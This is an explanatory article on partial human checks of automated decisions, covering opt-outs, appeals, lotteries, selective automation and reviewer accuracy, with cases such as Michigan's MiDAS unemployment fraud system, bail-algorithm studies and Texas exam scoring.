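# Between full automation and full human review: opt-outs, appeals, lotteries and other partial human checks on automated decisions

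## Who gets a human: the choices between checking every case and checking none

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or in effect settles, without a person judging the case. Employers use them to sift job applications, lenders to grant credit, and public agencies to assess benefit claims. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets two conditions in its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026): the decision has no meaningful human involvement, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Software that refuses someone a mortgage meets both conditions, while a shopping website that picks which shoes to show a visitor meets only the first.

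Automated decision-making includes systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS also warns that a person at the end of the process may change very little. If an official accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is in effect automated, what some scholars call "quasi-automation".

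A human reviewer examines an individual case and has the authority to change the result. An override occurs when the reviewer replaces the software's decision with a different one. Lawyers often use the looser phrase "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define it as an individual involved in a single, particular decision, and they deliberately include people who only rubber-stamp what the software proposes.

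An organisation can have a human review every case, some cases or none. If it chooses some, a person or a process has to select which ones.

### One job application, from data to outcome

Crootof and colleagues describe a company that uses an algorithm to screen all its applicants. Each candidate submits a résumé and a video answering written questions. The software scans the résumé for particular terms and the video for traits such as perseverance, then rejects anyone who doesn't meet set criteria.

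Suppose the software scores each application from 0 to 100, and the employer invites everyone who scores at least 70 to an interview. One applicant has run a family business for ten years but describes the work in words the software does not look for. She scores 66 and receives a rejection email that evening.

A person could have stepped in at several points. Before the software scored the application, the applicant could have asked for a recruiter to judge it instead. After the software read the résumé, a clerk could have checked that it had done so correctly. The score of 66 was close to the threshold, so the employer could have sent the application to a recruiter along with other near misses. A recruiter could have confirmed every rejection before the employer sent the emails. After receiving the email, the applicant could have asked for a person to review the decision. Months later, the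 employer could have checked a sample of rejected applications to estimate how many good candidates it had lost.

People chose the number 70 and the terms the software looks for. As Crootof and colleagues put it, "It's humans all the way down." But those people set a rule for everyone and never open this applicant's file, so their involvement does not give her a human reviewer.

If she could have done the job well, her rejection is a wrongful rejection, meaning that the process refused someone who meets the standard. A wrongful approval is the opposite mistake, accepting someone who does not meet it. Raising the software's threshold to 80 would reduce wrongful approvals and increase wrongful rejections, and lowering it would do the reverse. People know when an employer has turned them down, and some of them complain, but a person approved by mistake has no reason to. The employer sees how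 its bad hires perform but learns nothing about the work of the people it rejected.

Many real processes have several stages, some manual and some automatic. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that such a process can have adequate human input in general while software alone decides some people's cases. In the hiring example, everyone who scores 70 or more meets a recruiter at the interview. The employer can therefore truthfully describe its hiring as a human process, even though applicants who score below 70 never meet anyone.

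### Why organisations automate, and why they keep people

Volume is the most obvious reason to automate. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) credits automation with handling large numbers of applications consistently and quickly, and its guidance for jobseekers, *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), gives graduate and early-career recruitment as a typical use. Cost is another reason. Crootof and colleagues observe that copying a cancer-diagnosis algorithm a thousand times is cheaper than training a thousand oncologists. Consistency matters too, because human decisions vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. The same article cites research in which juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. Software that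 receives the same inputs should return the same answer regardless of such events.

The first reason to keep people involved is that they can notice when a rule does not fit an unusual case. Software tends to do well on situations like those its designers had in mind and badly on the rest. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare claim in which the income records contradict the income the claimant declared, or in which the hardship is real but undocumented. It recommends that the system alert an official to such a claim and hand it over where necessary.

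Correcting errors is one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues identify for the human. A person may also be there to give reasons, to treat the affected individual with dignity, to take the blame when things go wrong, or to slow the process down. Some of these aims have little to do with accuracy, and pursuing them may even reduce it. An organisation therefore needs to know what it wants its reviewers for before it chooses their cases. Whether reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce is a separate, empirical question.

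### MiDAS: automation without adequate review

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, opened to claimants in October 2013. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency wanted software that would decide as much of the claims process as possible, including whether a claimant had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), a lawsuit brought by claimants, the federal district court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees (chains of if-then rules) that the agency had written.

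According to the court, when MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a person had claimed, it sent that person a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those on paper had 14. A claimant who didn't answer was found to have knowingly misled the agency. So was a claimant who gave certain multiple-choice answers, even if they wrote that any false statement was unintentional. MiDAS was not programmed to determine intent. It then issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If no appeal arrived within 30 days, it began collecting the money, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

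Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, had moved, and said the questionnaires went to her old address. In the agency's log, a staff member's username appears beside the opening of her fraud cases, but the decisions are marked "batch", which meant an automatic step. The status changes took seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nonetheless attributed the findings to a human examiner. The state collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk. She conceded that she had reported her wages wrongly, but said it was a mistake.

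CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, had suggested a different design, in which MiDAS would only recommend decisions and an examiner would review each one. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so overriding the software would have taken more effort than accepting its recommendation.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told its director that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, the US Department of Labor wrote that a fraud determination required a full investigation and "may not be made by an automated system", as the district court recounted in a second *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* opinion (2021).

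The best figure for how often MiDAS was wrong comes from the state's own review, which the agency reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Staff re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. They reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had decided, or roughly 34,000 cases. The widely cited figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier state check of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public covered in *State review* (2016).

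The 85 per cent is easy to misread, because in most of the reversals, among both the computer's cases and those with staff involvement, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. MiDAS was much better at spotting a possible overpayment than at establishing fraud, and the fraud finding triggered the penalty. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million as a result of its reviews.

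The same review covered 22,589 cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, and staff reversed 44 per cent of them. Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and the referred cases may have differed from the start, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent is not a reliable measure of the value of having a human involved. Staff who decided fraud cases themselves also worked from the same logic trees. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim update on the cases with staff involvement, traced 72 per cent of the reversals to the agency's practice of averaging wages over a whole quarter. An investigator who accepts such an average will make the same mistake as the computer. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter and then lost the job would appear, after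 averaging, to have earned $500 in every week, including the eight weeks for which they truthfully reported no wages.

On paper, claimants had a generous right of appeal. A federal appeals court, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), listed a new determination by the agency, a hearing before an administrative law judge, a rehearing, an appeal commission and finally the state courts. Yet appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period, about 7 per cent. Michigan left it to the accused to choose which cases a judge would see, but the district court found that, because of errors in notifying claimants, many learned of the fraud finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed. The appeals court in *Cahoo* granted two agency supervisors immunity from the remaining claims. In a separate case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme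 Court allowed a suit for damages to continue, and Michigan Public (2022) reported that the suit might cover up to 40,000 people.

### Who or what picks the cases

The designs for partial human checking differ mainly in who or what does the picking.

| Who or what picks | Design | When the person acts | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's case goes to a person | Full human review | Before the decision | Decide the case |
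| The software | Selective automation | Before the decision | Decide the case |
| The affected person | Opt-out | Before the decision | Decide the case |
| The affected person | Appeal | After the decision | Change the result |
| Chance | Access lottery | Before or after | Decide the case or change the result |
| Chance | Random bypass | At the next stage of selection | Judge an applicant whom the software has not screened |
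| Chance | Random audit | Usually after the decision | Record an error, and sometimes correct it |
| Nobody | Full automation | Never | Nothing |

Under selective automation, software decides the cases where its estimated uncertainty is low and sends the rest to people. This requires software that can estimate its uncertainty and a process for handing cases over. The EDPS cautions that organisations often assume the handover will happen when nobody has built a process for it.

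An opt-out lets a person choose, before a decision is made, to have a human judge them instead of software. An appeal lets them ask a human to look at the case again afterwards. Take-up is the share of entitled people who use the right, and the reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. If few people use the right, most mistakes can remain even when reviewers change many of the decisions they see.

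Organisations can use chance in several ways. An access lottery randomly picks which cases get a human reviewer when there are too few reviewers for everyone. Random bypass sends a random share of applicants past the software's screen to the next stage. One reason to use it is systemic rejection, in which the same person is rejected everywhere they apply, for instance because all the employers use similar software. In a random audit, people check a random sample of decisions to measure how often the software errs. A partial lottery decides some outcomes by chance. The organisation accepts the strongest cases, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest.

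Sortition is the older word for choosing people by lot, traditionally to fill public offices or juries. The word can also cover an access lottery, which chooses by lot the people whose cases a human will judge. Appeals and selective automation are familiar practices, but the access lottery is mainly theoretical.

Reviewing a case before the decision goes out delays the result, including for people whom the software would have judged correctly. If the review comes afterwards, someone may already have lost wages, as in Michigan, or the job may have gone to someone else. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary on UK recruitment, says that an employer who wants a decision not to count as automated must ensure that a human can influence it before it takes effect.

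Reviewers also differ in what they can do about a mistake, and this doesn't always match their formal powers. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. An auditor with no authority to override decisions can still be useful, because an audit aims to find out how the software performs across many cases.

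An essay in Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, separates two complaints that people tend to conflate when they demand a human. One is that the machine got the facts of their case wrong and they are owed a correct answer. The other is that the machine is badly made and nobody should be subject to it. The essay favours the second, and would address it through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. These could have exposed the fault in Michigan's wage averaging early on, but returning Mendyk's money would have required a further step.

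## How much a human reviewer improves a decision

A reviewer can correct wrong decisions but can also overturn right ones. Review reduces errors overall only if the reviewer corrects more decisions than they wrongly overturn, which depends partly on how many were wrong to begin with.

### The break-even error rate

Take decisions with only two possible outcomes, such as approving or rejecting a claim. Let e be the share of the reviewed decisions that are wrong, f the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and b the probability that the reviewer spoils a right one. As a share of all the reviewed decisions, review removes e × f errors and adds (1 − e) × b new ones. It therefore helps only if

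e × f > (1 − e) × b,

which is the same as e > b / (f + b).

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of wrong decisions (f = 0.6) and spoils 10 per cent of right ones (b = 0.1). The break-even error rate is 0.1 / 0.7, or one in seven. The table shows what this reviewer would do to 1,000 decisions, depending on how many the software got wrong.

| Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
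|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 106 |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 143 | 86 | 86 | 143 |
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 190 |

This reviewer has real skill, being six times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. But if the software errs once in twenty cases, review more than doubles the number of errors, because right decisions far outnumber wrong ones. If the software errs once in fifty cases, the same reviewer would have to keep b, the share of right decisions overridden, below about 1.2 per cent to reduce errors at all.

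In other words, more than half of the overrides must be correct. In the second row of the table, only 30 of the reviewer's 125 overrides are improvements. A high reversal rate is therefore poor evidence that review works, unless someone also checks which reversals were right.

Even a poor reviewer can improve on very bad software. If Michigan's staff were right to reverse 85 per cent of the computer's unappealed fraud findings, e was 0.85 there, and a reviewer who tossed a coin over each case (f and b both 0.5) would have cut the error rate to 50 per cent. The benefit of review depends on the error rate among the cases that reach the reviewer, so an organisation might have people review only the cases where the software is unsure.

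Errors often differ in how much harm they do, but the condition weights them equally. Suppose an employer has a recruiter review only the rejections, and considers a wrongful rejection c times as bad as a wrongful approval. Review then reduces harm when c × e × f exceeds (1 − e) × b. If c is 3, the break-even error rate for the reviewer in the table falls from one in seven to one in nineteen. If wrongful approvals are instead three times as bad, as they might be when an airline hires pilots, the break-even rate rises to one in three.

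### Do people improve on the software?

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of a statistical rule. The rule did at least as well in nearly all of them. Meehl accepted that clinicians should sometimes overrule a formula, for example when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but his doctor knows he has just broken his leg.

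*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) refers to decades of research in which statistical models outperformed human experts at prediction. Most of that research, though, compared people and models working separately. A reviewer sees the model's answer and only needs to spot the cases where an unusual fact makes it wrong, which could be easier or harder than making the whole forecast.

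*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, software alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output. People with software did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or software alone, whichever was better.

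That average combines two opposite results. When people alone were more accurate than the software, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the software was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than using the software alone.

One experiment in the set shows both patterns, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate software. The software was right 73 per cent of the time at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. On the hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people using the software 69 per cent, so their involvement lowered the software's accuracy by four percentage points. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and people using the software 90. To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent, the participants must have corrected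 at least 63 per cent of the software's errors, and more if they also overrode some of its correct answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. When an organisation automates a task because software does it better than its staff, those staff are therefore the reviewers least likely to help. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and software has improved a great deal since, so it presumably now outperforms staff more often. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a weak guide to any particular office.

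Studies of managers and officials at work have found similar results, with some important exceptions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judge decided. By law, judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct whatever their skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at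 the same release rate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the researchers could estimate it from judges who released nearly everyone in a given risk group, because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. The two groups overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have used override rates to tell which judges were better.

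*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with the tool by 5.6 percentage points but did not measurably change the share of wrong decisions. The tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

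The judge was clearly preferable to the tool if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, the data clearly favoured neither. They also had Llama 3, an open language model, make decisions from the tool's inputs. Like the tool, it was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how a judge would compare with one of those.

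The two bail studies used different tools, places and methods, so their results need not conflict. Both are compatible with the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, where the value of adding a person depended heavily on how good the software was compared with the person.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People who work with software tend to rely too much on its output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. It can lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it, or an error of commission, in which a person follows the software's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong. A recruiter who reads that an applicant ran a business for ten years, sees the score of 66 and confirms the rejection may be making an error of commission.

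Automated recommendations can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a later experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result.

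The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to disregard software after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person. In the break-even condition, automation bias lowers both f and b, because the reviewer overrides fewer outputs, whether correct or incorrect, while aversion can raise both. A reviewer who approves every output has an f and a b of zero. That reviewer does not make the decisions less accurate, but the organisation pays a salary for no gain in accuracy and may believe it has a safeguard.

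A little extra work is enough to put people off correcting an error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had staged the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people treat output they believe comes from AI, not how any particular model performs. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group accepted more wrong figures. Participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

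An organisation worried about rubber-stamping could reverse the arrangement the consultancy proposed in Michigan and require reviewers to give a written reason for agreeing with the software, at least in some cases.

Lack of time has a similar effect. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), a paper about diagnosis, describes automation bias as most dangerous when the operator is under time pressure, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people kept closer to an AI system's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Fatigue probably has the same effect, since accepting the system's answer takes the least effort, but this is an inference from studies of time and effort, not a measured effect.

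A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree. Without it, f is zero however much the reviewer notices, and some of Poland's employment advisers were close to that position. But authority alone is not enough. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Under those seven, the reviewer should generally be able to overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information independently.

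Green argues that none of these requirements is reliable. American judges can already overrule risk scores, and often do so to detain people whom the algorithm would release. Explaining the software's output has not made people better at using it, and sometimes makes them trust wrong answers more. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

His second objection, a political one, is that requiring human oversight makes doubtful software look safe to adopt and shifts blame to the person at the end of the process when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they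 use an algorithm. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using software that nobody trusts without many overrides.

The arithmetic supports his last point, because review does the most good when e is high, which is also when replacing the software is most worthwhile. His more general pessimism goes somewhat further than the evidence. It rests largely on reviewers' average performance, which obscures the tenth of bail judges who beat the algorithm and the workplaces where ordinary staff caught mistakes.

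### Reviewers who caught errors

Green himself mentions one such workplace, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, call workers there saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The county later discovered and publicly disclosed that a technical fault had distorted some of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore recalculate the scores and see what workers had done when the score they were shown was wrong.

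The system flagged the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Workers still closed 34 per cent of all flagged cases this way, and 43 per cent of those that a correct score would not have flagged, so they were only moderately good at picking out the mistaken flags. The 43 per cent isn't quite a measurement of f, because "mistaken" means only that the displayed score differed from the recalculated one, and the child might still have been in danger.

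Workers did better when the fault had made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent nearly 60 per cent of those with understated scores for investigation, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. The outcomes suggest they were right, as more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases.

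De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several explanations. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records in a separate system that the fault had not affected. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores, and the researchers suspect that a neat summary of the data might have discouraged workers from looking at the original records. Because this was a study of past decisions, it cannot establish which of these mattered. New staff who have never worked without the score might do worse.

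A later trial in another US child-protection agency supports the idea that the workers' own information is valuable. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of social workers assessing 4,681 children could consult a risk score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had the score. Those teams investigated no more families overall, and they did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. In their notes, they paid more attention to changes in a family's circumstances. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the team had recorded uncertainty.

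Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than their finding that injuries fell, because no group of children had their cases decided by software alone. The agency couldn't legally or practically have set up such a group.

A third example, from recruitment, concerns fairness rather than accuracy. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a CV database. Recruiters could look through the list or skip it, and then search the database themselves. For each process, Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means parity and a lower figure means women were under-represented.

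| Process | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched | 0.854 |

The last figure combines two stages. The ratio was 0.791 among the candidates recruiters picked from the software's list, which was better than the list itself but slightly below what recruiters achieved without it. It was 0.876 among the candidates they found by searching afterwards. Recruiters who could only accept or reject the software's suggestions would have produced a less balanced shortlist than recruiters who could also add people.

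Recruiters decided when to use the list, partly according to how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the software may not have caused the difference between the last two rows of the table. Jobindex also does not know which candidates the employers hired, and the study cannot show whether recruiters found better applicants or only a more even mix.

### What makes a reviewer better

The most consistent advantage reviewers have in these studies is information that the software lacks. The call workers had information from the telephone call, and the bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have used facts outside its inputs well. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the successful ones attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the unsuccessful ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. Extra information therefore helps only if the reviewer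 picks out the right parts of it. Michigan's investigators had no information advantage because they worked from the same averaged wages as the computer.

Another approach is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Green calls it promising despite his doubts. However, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People who have committed to an answer may hold on to it whether the software is right or wrong, which would raise b along with f. Reviewers who decide first also have to do the whole task, so the organisation saves little of their time.

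A reviewer needs time to use the other advantages. The call workers could open the family's records and check, whereas the bail judges mostly decided from a short report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Explanations from the software can save time, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. A recruiter can check a note such as "rejected because the CV lists no management experience" by looking at the CV, but can't check a list of forty weighted factors that way.

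Accurate software can make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when given a better system. If f falls as the software improves, the break-even error rate rises while the actual error rate drops, so review becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy.

Feedback should help, because reviewers cannot learn which of their overrides were mistakes unless someone tells them. At Jobindex, candidates can respond to the recruiter who contacts them, and recruiters who used the software's list produced more gender-balanced shortlists over 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that these recruiters were learning the software's strengths and weaknesses, but they did not test this.

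In many jobs, people learn about only some of their mistakes. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about a detained one who would have stayed out of trouble. Angelova and colleagues found that the less successful judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve. Public pressure had a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, and misconduct barely changed.

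An organisation could also try to give the work to its best reviewers, but it would need to know who they are. The bail data had about 600 cases per judge on average, yet the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to reliably identify those in the successful tenth.

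## Sending uncertain cases to people

Selective automation is meant to give reviewers the cases the software is most likely to get wrong. The software gives each case a confidence score, which is its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The organisation picks a threshold, the software decides every case that scores at or above it, and people decide the rest.

The software's confidence in a decision is different from the score behind it. In the hiring example, confidence can be fairly high for an applicant who scores 20 or 95, but not for the one who scores 66.

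The design relies on calibration, meaning that the confidence scores match how often the software is right. For example, it should be right in about 90 per cent of the cases to which it gives 90 per cent confidence.

### Setting the threshold

The standard rule is that software should hand a case to a person when the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from handing the case over. The rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best trade-off between errors and rejections. "Rejecting" a case here means declining to decide it, not turning the applicant down.

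For a yes-or-no decision, suppose an error carries a penalty of 1 and handing the case to a person carries a penalty of c. The software approves if the probability that the applicant qualifies is above 1 − c, refuses if it is below c, and hands over anything in between. With c at 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), people decide the cases where that probability is between 20 and 80 per cent.

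Chow's c has to cover both the reviewer's time and the reviewer's mistakes. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, separates them. Let q be the probability that the software is right, L the loss from an error, k the cost of a review and r the probability that the result is still wrong after review. An automatic decision has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and a reviewed one has k + rL. Review is therefore cheaper when

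q < 1 − r − k/L.

Suppose a benefits agency puts the cost of a wrong decision at £200 and the cost of a review at £10, and its reviewers get 5 per cent of cases wrong. The threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05, or 90 per cent. The agency has 1,000 claims, which fall into four groups.

| Software's confidence | Claims | Expected errors if software decides |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 600 | 18 |
| 92% | 200 | 16 |
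| 85% | 120 | 18 |
| 65% | 80 | 28 |

The agency should send the last two groups to people. These 200 claims contain 46 of the 80 expected errors, and review cuts the 46 to 10.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors left | Cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 0 | 80 | £16,000 |
| People decide the 100 most doubtful | 100 | 54 | £11,800 |
| People decide everything below 90% | 200 | 44 | £10,800 |
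| People decide everything | 1,000 | 50 | £20,000 |

Reviewing every claim leaves more errors than reviewing a fifth of them, because the software is wrong on 3 per cent of the 600 easiest claims and the reviewers are wrong on 5 per cent.

The second row shows what happens if the agency can review only 100 claims. Chow solved this version of the problem in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that the solution has the same form whether the organisation fixes a price per handover, a maximum error rate for the automated cases or a minimum share of cases to automate. The organisation ranks the cases by expected error and hands over those with the highest. Random selection matters only when cases tie at the threshold. Here all 80 claims at 65 per cent get a reviewer,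 and the agency can draw lots among the 120 claims at 85 per cent for the other 20 places.

### Learning to defer

The example assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on every claim, but a claim that is hard for the software may be hard for people too. If reviewers get 15 per cent of the doubtful claims wrong, the threshold falls to 80 per cent, and the 120 claims at 85 per cent should stay with the software.

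Learning to defer makes this comparison for each case. Developers train the system on past cases that include both the correct answer and the human's answer, so it learns where the human tends to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the basic rule that a case should go to the human only if the human is at least as likely as the software to be right about it.

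Suppose the software has a 55 per cent chance of being right on one claim, and the reviewer, who has the same muddled paperwork, has a 50 per cent chance. On a second claim, the software has a 92 per cent chance, but the reviewer can telephone the claimant's employer and has a 98 per cent chance. A plain 90 per cent threshold sends the first claim to a person and automates the second. Learning to defer automates the first and sends the second to a person. Reviewing the second claim costs £10 but saves £12 on average, because it cuts the chance of a £200 error by six percentage points.

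The first claimant gets a decision that is little better than a coin toss, and no human sees it. Not sending the case to a reviewer is the right choice if the agency wants accuracy and has no way to get more evidence. If a reviewer could ask the claimant for the missing documents, the 50 per cent figure would be too low. If the agency also employs reviewers to explain decisions or to treat people with dignity, a rule based only on errors will send them the wrong cases.

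The method also needs a record of how reviewers decided cases whose correct answers are known. Many offices have no such record, and much of the research uses simulated experts instead.

### Exam scoring in Texas

Texas uses selective automation in its state school tests, known as STAAR. An automated engine has scored most of the written answers since December 2023. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine's confidence value estimates how likely a human is to give the same score. Low-confidence answers are often on the border between two score points.

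The agency's report on the spring 2024 reading and writing tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, covers 9.69 million answers. The engine alone scored about 72 per cent of them. People scored the rest, which consisted of the engine's least confident tenth, answers with unusual features, and a random sample of about 10 per cent. Scorers did not see the engine's score, so it could not influence them, and their score was final. The engine scored the low-confidence answers badly, which suggests that low confidence was a good basis for sending answers to people.

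The savings are large. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year. An agency spokesperson said that scoring everything by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*).

Schools can ask for a human to rescore an answer. They made 64,489 such requests for the spring 2026 reading tests, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had set 58 per cent of the raised scores and people 42 per cent, although people score only about a quarter of the answers. It doesn't follow that people score less accurately than the engine, because they were given the borderline answers and the schools chose which scores to challenge.

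### Confident errors

About 7,700 of the raised scores were originally the engine's. Some of these changes will reflect differences of opinion between two readers. The others show the most basic weakness of selective automation, that nobody looks at a case when the software is wrong but confident. Michigan's MiDAS is an extreme example because its rules could produce a finding of fraud without estimating how likely it was to be right.

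Catching such errors by raising the threshold takes many reviews. In the benefits example, people would have to review 600 claims to find the 18 errors in the most confident group. That is about 33 reviews per error, compared with about three in the least confident group. The reviewers are also less accurate than the software on those 600 claims.

The usual remedy is a random audit of the automated decisions. It corrects only the errors in the sample, and the sample may have to be large. Lonkar calculates that an organisation would have to check about 2,995 independent cases and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below one in a thousand. Texas has a sample many times that size, and the engine met all of the agency's performance criteria on it.

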